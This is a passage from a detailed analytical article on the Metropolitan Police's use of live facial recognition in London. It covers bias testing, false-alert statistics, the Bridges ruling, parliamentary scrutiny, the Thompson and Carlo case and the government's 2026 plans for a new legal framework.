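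For questions of bias, the effective sample is closer to 405 people than to 4,000 passes, because errors cluster in particular people. Both false alerts at 0.62 came from the same black woman. In NPL's separate test of retrospective searches, one volunteer scored above 0.6 against five different strangers.

At lower thresholds there were enough errors to show a pattern. Oswald told the committee that at a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 people falsely matched were black. One black volunteer in five was falsely matched to somebody on the 178,000-image list, compared with fewer than one white volunteer in 50. The difference was statistically significant. In his evidence, Mansfield acknowledged the bias but said he believed the Met had not been using such thresholds.

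The bias is unlikely to begin exactly at the threshold where it becomes statistically significant. A stricter threshold removes the weaker false matches from every group, and those that remain can still fall mostly on black people but be too few for a test to detect the difference. At 0.64 there were no false matches left to compare. This makes it hard to defend the Met's claim, also quoted in Clapham Nub News, that the study was "large enough to ensure any demographic differences would be seen". Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) makes the more careful claim that there were settings at which the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

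### One version, from the outside

Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where operationally possible. Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* noted in 2024 that no law or formal policy set the threshold, and that Chiswick thought police might lower it in an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack. There may be a good case for lowering it then, since people could die if police missed an attacker, but doing so would move the software towards the settings where NPL found bias.

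Michael Birtwistle objected that the test was "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", set in a very particular way. He told the MPs that its results could not be generalised to other software, later versions, poor lighting or low-quality watchlist images, and that the law did not clearly require forces to test at all. His criticism of the setting was slightly unfair, since Mansfield had tried five thresholds and published all the results, including the bad ones. His point about versions has held up better, because the Met later installed updates from NEC.

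Mansfield described a further limit. His team tested the algorithm as a black box, so they did not know which faces NEC had trained it on or which problems its developers had tried to fix. The measured result matters more than the training data to someone walking past a camera, but an audit of the algorithm's development would matter more to a force deciding whether to trust an update. It might show why the errors involved black volunteers and whether NEC had fixed the cause. Mansfield said that an international standards committee was working on how to audit such surveillance systems.

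Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on ‘improved’ facial recognition* reported that both forces recommitted to the technology after the test, while civil society groups maintained that police would still use it in a discriminatory way. The groups objected to how police would use the software as well as to its accuracy. Even if the algorithm works equally well on every face, police will still approach mostly one group if they put the cameras in that group's neighbourhoods or fill the watchlist with its members.

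### The make-up of the watchlist

Butler asked for a demographic breakdown of the watchlist. Chiswick said there was none, because the Met chose people by type of crime and did not consider the balance of the list. She added that the Met would never draw up a list that was 90 per cent one group. "But if you do not measure it, how do you know?" Butler asked. Chiswick replied that the Met deleted its lists and had "no policing purpose" for keeping or processing the data to find out.

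The Metropolitan Police gave much the same answer in July 2024 to a freedom of information request about the age, gender and ethnicity of people on its ten most recent lists. It said it did not hold the information because it had deleted the lists.

Deletion is a good reason for not having the old lists, but staff could still count the people in each group before deleting a list and keep only the totals. The Met could probably do this without much difficulty, since it had supplied NPL with custody images in roughly equal numbers by sex and by self-defined ethnicity.

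Mansfield also gave a reason to record the demographic make-up of watchlists. He found that the fairness of false alerts depends on a watchlist's make-up and size, and he had to guess the make-up of a Met list from arrest statistics. He suggested that police might use NPL's volunteer photographs to check a particular list for bias before deploying it. Chiswick was therefore relying on the study as evidence of fairness while declining to record information that Mansfield treated as necessary for judging it. The public sector equality duty, which was at issue in *Bridges*, is another reason to record this information.

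### False alerts since the hearing

The Met's deployments have since become a far larger test than NPL's, though the Met knows less reliably who was in the crowd. In the year to September 2025, eight of the ten people the system wrongly flagged were black. In its annual report, the Met called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC. The force also said independent testing continued to show consistent performance across demographic groups, Police Professional reported.

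Whether eight out of ten is statistically significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black, and the cameras do not record that. The London Assembly cited research by one of its members, Zoë Garbett, which found that over half of the 2024 deployments took place in areas with above-average black populations. The highest share cited was 40 per cent, in Thornton Heath, Croydon. Even if every crowd had been 40 per cent black, the chance of eight or more of the ten false alerts falling on black people would be about 1.2 per cent. That chance rises above the usual 5 per cent cut-off only if about half of the people scanned were black. The Met's claim might hold under a different comparison, for instance with the ethnic mix of the watchlist, but that would not show whether black passers-by face a higher risk.

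The risk of being wrongly flagged is small for everyone. If 40 per cent of the crowd was black, as assumed above, the system wrongly flagged about one in 150,000 black passers-by and one in 900,000 others, a sixfold difference. If the share was smaller, the difference was larger. NPL's 4,000 passes were too few to reveal errors this rare. The Met's deployment record does not give the ethnicity of the people involved in the 17 confirmed false alerts of 2026, which would help to show whether black people are more likely to be wrongly flagged.

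NPL has also reused its 2022 footage to test live software from another supplier, Corsight. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports results very similar to NEC's. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's own scale, the software recognised 89 per cent of listed people and, with 18,000 images, raised a false alert for about 1 in 5,700 passers-by. Only three people (an Asian man, a black man and a black woman) triggered false alerts, which is too few to show a significant difference.

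At a setting of 50, the difference between groups was significant, and NPL judged the software not equitable. It estimated that with an 18,000-image list, black women would trigger false alerts on about 1 pass in 375, while white volunteers had none. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards for police, suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. Recognition rates followed a different pattern from those of NEC's software, with black men highest at 96 per cent and black women close to the average.

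Two companies' algorithms have shown the same weakness in false alerts, but the results are not independent. NPL used almost the same volunteers and custody images in both tests, so a few people with faces that are unusually easy to confuse with others could have affected both. Testing with new volunteers would be a better check than running another algorithm on the old footage.

Birtwistle's warning also applies to retrospective searches. NEC's algorithm made no errors on these in the 2022 test, but the Police National Database uses different software, from Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested that software on the same volunteers and found bias.

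## The Bridges ruling, the legal basis and oversight

When MPs asked why the Met did not use LFR more widely, Chiswick repeatedly cited *Bridges*. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, brought the case with support from the campaign group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal in 2020 (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*). Tomlinson (2020) noted in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* that it was the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

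Bridges complained about two deployments. In one, on 21 December 2017, police parked a van in Queen Street, a busy shopping area in Cardiff, from 8 am to 4 pm. They were looking for 919 people: one suspected of a serious crime, 382 wanted on warrants, and 536 other suspects, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The system raised ten alerts, eight of them correct, and officers made two arrests. Bridges said he was within about three metres of the van before he realised what it was.

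On 27 March 2018, the force pointed its cameras at the entrance to a defence exhibition, where protesters had caused damage and made hoax bomb calls in earlier years. The watchlists covered 347 people wanted on warrants, 161 suspects and people arrested at the previous year's event. The only alert correctly identified a woman who had made a false bomb report the year before, and police took no action. Bridges was protesting outside. The force could not check whether its cameras had scanned him on either day, but accepted for the purposes of the case that they had.

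### Too much discretion over "who" and "where"

Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, police may interfere with a person's private life only if they act "in accordance with the law" and proportionately. A force's own published policy can count as law for this purpose, but it must be clear enough for people to foresee how police will use the power and must not let officers use it arbitrarily. Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three.

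| Ground of appeal | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The use of LFR was not "in accordance with the law" | Succeeded | Officers had too much discretion over whom to list and where to put cameras |
| It was disproportionate | Failed | The effect on Bridges was negligible |
| The data protection impact assessment was inadequate | Succeeded | It wrongly assumed that the force was complying with Article 8 |
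| The High Court should have ruled on the force's policy for handling sensitive data | Failed | The deployments came before the 2018 Act that required such a policy |
| The force breached the public sector equality duty | Succeeded | It had not checked whether the software was biased by race or sex |

One of the force's documents allowed its watchlist to include "persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to police. On location, the force could only point to a statement that it had used LFR at all kinds of events, from concerts to indoor arenas, which did not limit where officers could use it next. The judges declined to write a better policy themselves, but said the force lacked, for example, a rule requiring police to have reasonable grounds to think people on the watchlist would be at the location.

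The judges in Bridges also regarded the automatic deletion of unmatched faces as crucial, and hoped the rules would require it rather than merely describe it. Stringer's question about who audits deletion therefore matters more than it seemed to at the hearing, because the legality of LFR depends partly on the answer.

The reasoning on proportionality is more open to dispute. Bridges' lawyers wanted the court to count the effect on everyone who passed the cameras. The judges replied that a negligible effect does not become serious because many people experience it, and that the balance was "not a question of simple multiplication". But critics of LFR object mainly to the number of people scanned, and few claim that a single scan does much harm. The judges accepted that the balance might be different in a challenge to a general policy, whereas Bridges had complained about what police did to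 him on two particular days.

### Metcalfe's officer with a perfect memory

Stephen Metcalfe asked whether LFR did anything that a superhuman officer with a good view of the crowd could not. Chiswick said it did not, although no real officer could remember 10,000 faces. Metcalfe based his question about loading everyone the Met was looking for on this comparison. He reasoned that an officer who could remember them all would be free to approach any of them, and that police do not ask officers to forget after 24 hours who they are looking for. He wondered whether *Bridges* was a "sticking plaster" to placate opponents of the technology. Chiswick replied that judicial review does not work like that.

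Lawyers had already made much the same comparison in Police Law Blog's *Let's face it*, which discussed *Bridges* by imagining scores of officers with photographic memories at public gatherings. The Court of Appeal accepted that police may watch and photograph people in public, but did not treat LFR as equivalent because it was new, automatically processed sensitive biometric data, and captured huge numbers of people in whom police had no interest. The judges placed it somewhere between taking ordinary photographs and keeping people's fingerprints and DNA.

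Metcalfe's argument is strongest for a single passer-by, who may lose less privacy to software that deletes their face at once than to an officer who remembers it. It is weaker for policing as a whole, because limited memory and staffing have kept down the number of people police can check. No officer has a perfect memory, so the law has never had to restrict one who does. The Met's cameras now scan millions of faces a year, so written rules have to replace those human limits.

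Chiswick said that *Bridges* prevented the Met from listing everybody, which went further than the ruling. The judges required clear criteria for listing people, but they set no maximum length for the list and did not object to the list of 536 suspects as such. A force could write a clear policy of listing every wanted person, though it would still have to show that this was necessary and proportionate. Chiswick's rule that people on the list must be likely to be nearby is closer to what the judges suggested.

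*Bridges* also did not settle whether police could connect a watchlist to all of London's CCTV. Bridges's lawyers had asked the judges to consider a national camera network that could track people's movements, but the judges refused because the case was about local deployments and they did not want to rule on hypothetical ones. Chiswick was right that the Met would need a separate justification for a London-wide system, but the courts have not ruled one out.

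### Common law and a "patchwork quilt"

No Act of Parliament specifically authorises LFR. Chiswick told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Met relied mainly on common law, which comes from judges' decisions and gives police a general power to obtain and store information to prevent and detect crime. She placed a "patchwork quilt" of statutes beneath it, including the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act. Guidance from the College of Policing sat below those, and she called it a "brilliant step forward" for forces that wanted to use the technology.

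Metcalfe asked Chiswick if she would like to change the restrictions. Chiswick doubted that Parliament should regulate each technology separately, because laws take so long to pass that they are out of date when they arrive. She thought this had happened to some extent with the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs covert surveillance. "Broader is probably better", she said, though she could see the law needing to change as AI developed.

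This is a good argument against writing a face-match threshold into a statute, since the next software update could make the threshold meaningless. It is a much weaker argument against a statute that specifies who may go on a watchlist, who must approve a deployment and who inspects it afterwards, because those rules would not need to change whenever NEC improved its algorithm.

### Advice, scrutiny and the 2023 bill

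The Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill, then before Parliament, would have abolished the separate offices of biometrics commissioner and surveillance camera commissioner, both held by Fraser Sampson. It would also have scrapped the government's code of practice on surveillance cameras. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked Chiswick whether this worried her. Chiswick said that oversight was already split between bodies for surveillance, biometrics and data, whose guidance overlapped. She wanted fewer bodies, asking better questions about how police used the technology.

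Carol Monaghan, of the Scottish National Party, objected that Chiswick kept talking about guidance and advice, which are different from scrutiny. Monaghan feared that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which would take over some of the work, only gave advice. Chiswick said the ICO did examine the Met's data protection assessments, but she could not say how it would change if the bill passed.

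Monaghan's distinction was sound, but she partly mixed up the two bodies. As the Court of Appeal noted in *Bridges*, the ICO had enforcement powers and the surveillance camera commissioner had none. Police had to take the camera code into account, but breaking it did not in itself make them liable. The bill would therefore have removed a specialist without enforcement powers and left a general regulator that had them but might not look as closely as the specialist could.

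Birtwistle thought the bill made matters worse. The judges in *Bridges* had found the legal framework inadequate even with the camera code in place, and now the government wanted to remove the code. An earlier House of Lords inquiry had counted about 30 bodies with some role in police technology. Birtwistle accepted that the bill would reduce the number of bodies but did not expect police to find the rules any clearer. He preferred to make one part of the ICO specifically responsible for biometrics, including a public register of their use, scientific standards and checks on proportionality.

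Oswald agreed that simpler did not necessarily mean clearer. She said many bodies had "fingers in the pie", but nobody was responsible for cooking it. She wanted a statutory framework with independent advisers who would follow each police technology from the first idea to its use on the street. Her answer to Monaghan was better than Chiswick's because it covered what the remaining body should do as well as how many bodies there should be.

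The bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election, and the commissioner's office survived.

### The custody photographs nobody asked about

Long Bailey came closest to raising the problem of unlawfully kept custody photographs when she asked how many images were on the Police National Database. Chiswick did not know and offered to reply in writing. Nobody asked how many of those images police should have deleted after the 2012 ruling.

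The problem is more serious for retrospective searches, which can return any face in the database, than for LFR, where police need a current reason to list someone. It still matters for LFR because watchlists draw on the same photographs. Under the camera code, forces were supposed to check regularly that such source databases were fit for purpose. A force can comply with *Bridges*, which dealt with who may go on a watchlist, while using a picture it had no right to keep.

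The committee's reports did little to settle these questions because they covered AI as a whole, with police use of LFR as one example among many. The interim report of August 2023 set out twelve challenges for AI governance, including bias and privacy. The final report followed in May 2024, after the government had called the election. Another parliamentary committee addressed the legal basis directly.

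### The Lords ask for a law

Chiswick appeared before the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee on 12 December 2023, with Mark Travis of South Wales Police. Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and former director of Liberty, pointed out that the Acts on the Met's list restrict police powers rather than create them, and asked where the authority for LFR came from. Chiswick agreed that no legislation specifically authorised LFR, but said *Bridges* had found common law sufficient.

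That was half right. The High Court had found in 2019 that common law gave police the power to use LFR. Both sides agreed on this by the time of the appeal, so the appeal judges did not have to decide it. They ruled instead that South Wales Police lacked adequate rules for using the power. Travis said that, without the clarity Chakrabarti wanted, the case had been "really helpful" because it gave forces a benchmark.

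The two forces had different procedures for meeting that benchmark. In South Wales, an assistant chief constable or someone more senior had to authorise a deployment, while in London a superintendent, two ranks lower, could do so. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, argued that an alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion, so officers who stop someone because of one depend on that person's voluntary co-operation. Ten weeks later, officers at London Bridge threatened Shaun Thompson with arrest when he refused to give his fingerprints.

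In January 2024 the Lords committee wrote to the Home Secretary, James Cleverly, saying that LFR lacked a clear legal foundation and calling for legislation and national standards. The government replied that existing law was enough.

### Thompson and Carlo's challenge

Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch sued the Met on 24 May 2024, exactly a year after Chiswick gave evidence to the MPs. The High Court decided the case in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026). The facial recognition software had matched Thompson to his brother, who was on the watchlist. The two judges, Holgate and Farbey, recorded that officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway.

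Eleven days after the claim, the Met asked for a pause while it reviewed its LFR policy, which it had decided to do in March. It accepted that some passages were unclear and might have made its approach seem more permissive than it intended. It published a new policy in September. In a settlement that December, the Met agreed to pay Thompson and the claimants agreed to drop their challenge to the old policy. The court therefore never decided whether the policy in force when officers stopped him was lawful. The remaining claim concerned only the new policy, which Chiswick defended as a witness for the Met.

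The new policy allows LFR in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations such as those at major events, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person is likely to be present. The claimants argued that police could still choose almost any busy part of London. They objected in particular that officers could use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot.

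The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. They took "operational experience" to mean the Met's collective knowledge, used alongside crime data, rather than an officer's hunch. Crowd size was not a criterion for choosing a site, and some quiet places qualified as hotspots while many busy ones did not. The policy also required officers to consider whether cameras might deter people from protesting. Together, these rules covered the "who" and "where" questions that South Wales Police had left unanswered. The judges also rejected the argument that LFR had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*.

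The judges refused to admit a mathematician's analysis of how much of London the policy covered, on the grounds that a power is not arbitrary just because it is broad. This is consistent with the legal test, which is whether rules control officers' choices. But the Met therefore won by showing that its rules were clear, without having to show that they were narrow, and a policy that defines hotspots precisely can still cover much of the city.

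The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, and *Bridges* had considered the effect on only one man, so neither case settles whether scanning millions of people to find a few thousand is proportionate. The claimants also did not bring a claim under the equality duty, so the judges did not examine the pattern of false alerts. The judges said the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also found that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal would follow.

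### The government changes its mind

Mark Rowley, the Met commissioner, called the judgment an important victory for public safety. In June 2026 he warned against a law specific to one technology, much as Chiswick had in 2023. The Home Office, under a Labour government, had already consulted on a new legal framework, from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026.

The government replied on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises a statute covering facial recognition, other biometrics and similar technologies, with specific powers and duties for those who use them. One independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. Police would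 have to follow a new statutory code, and any technology they used would need rigorous independent testing for bias.

Ministers thus abandoned the position they had inherited, that existing law was adequate. The Home Office now calls that law a "vast patchwork system". The plan includes the simpler oversight Chiswick asked for and adds the enforcement powers that Monaghan found missing. It also largely addresses Chiswick's and Rowley's concerns about outdated law, because it covers a range of technologies and Parliament could add others later.

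The Home Office says police would use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people "could be present" in an area. This proposed safeguard may be weak, because wanted people could be present almost anywhere in London. The judges in *Bridges* gave a stricter example, which required reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be there. If the new law keeps the press release's wording, it could permit deployments that would fail the judges' suggested test.

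William Webster, the current biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He had watched recent deployments, seen that practice differed between forces, and hoped national standards would correct this. But he said the government had not explained how it would define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards would be in the statute and which in the code, or whether the new body would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for ministers to lay before Parliament the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new law. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee announced another investigation by MPs in *New inquiry* (2026). It will examine whether police technologies, including LFR, deliver the benefits that forces expect.
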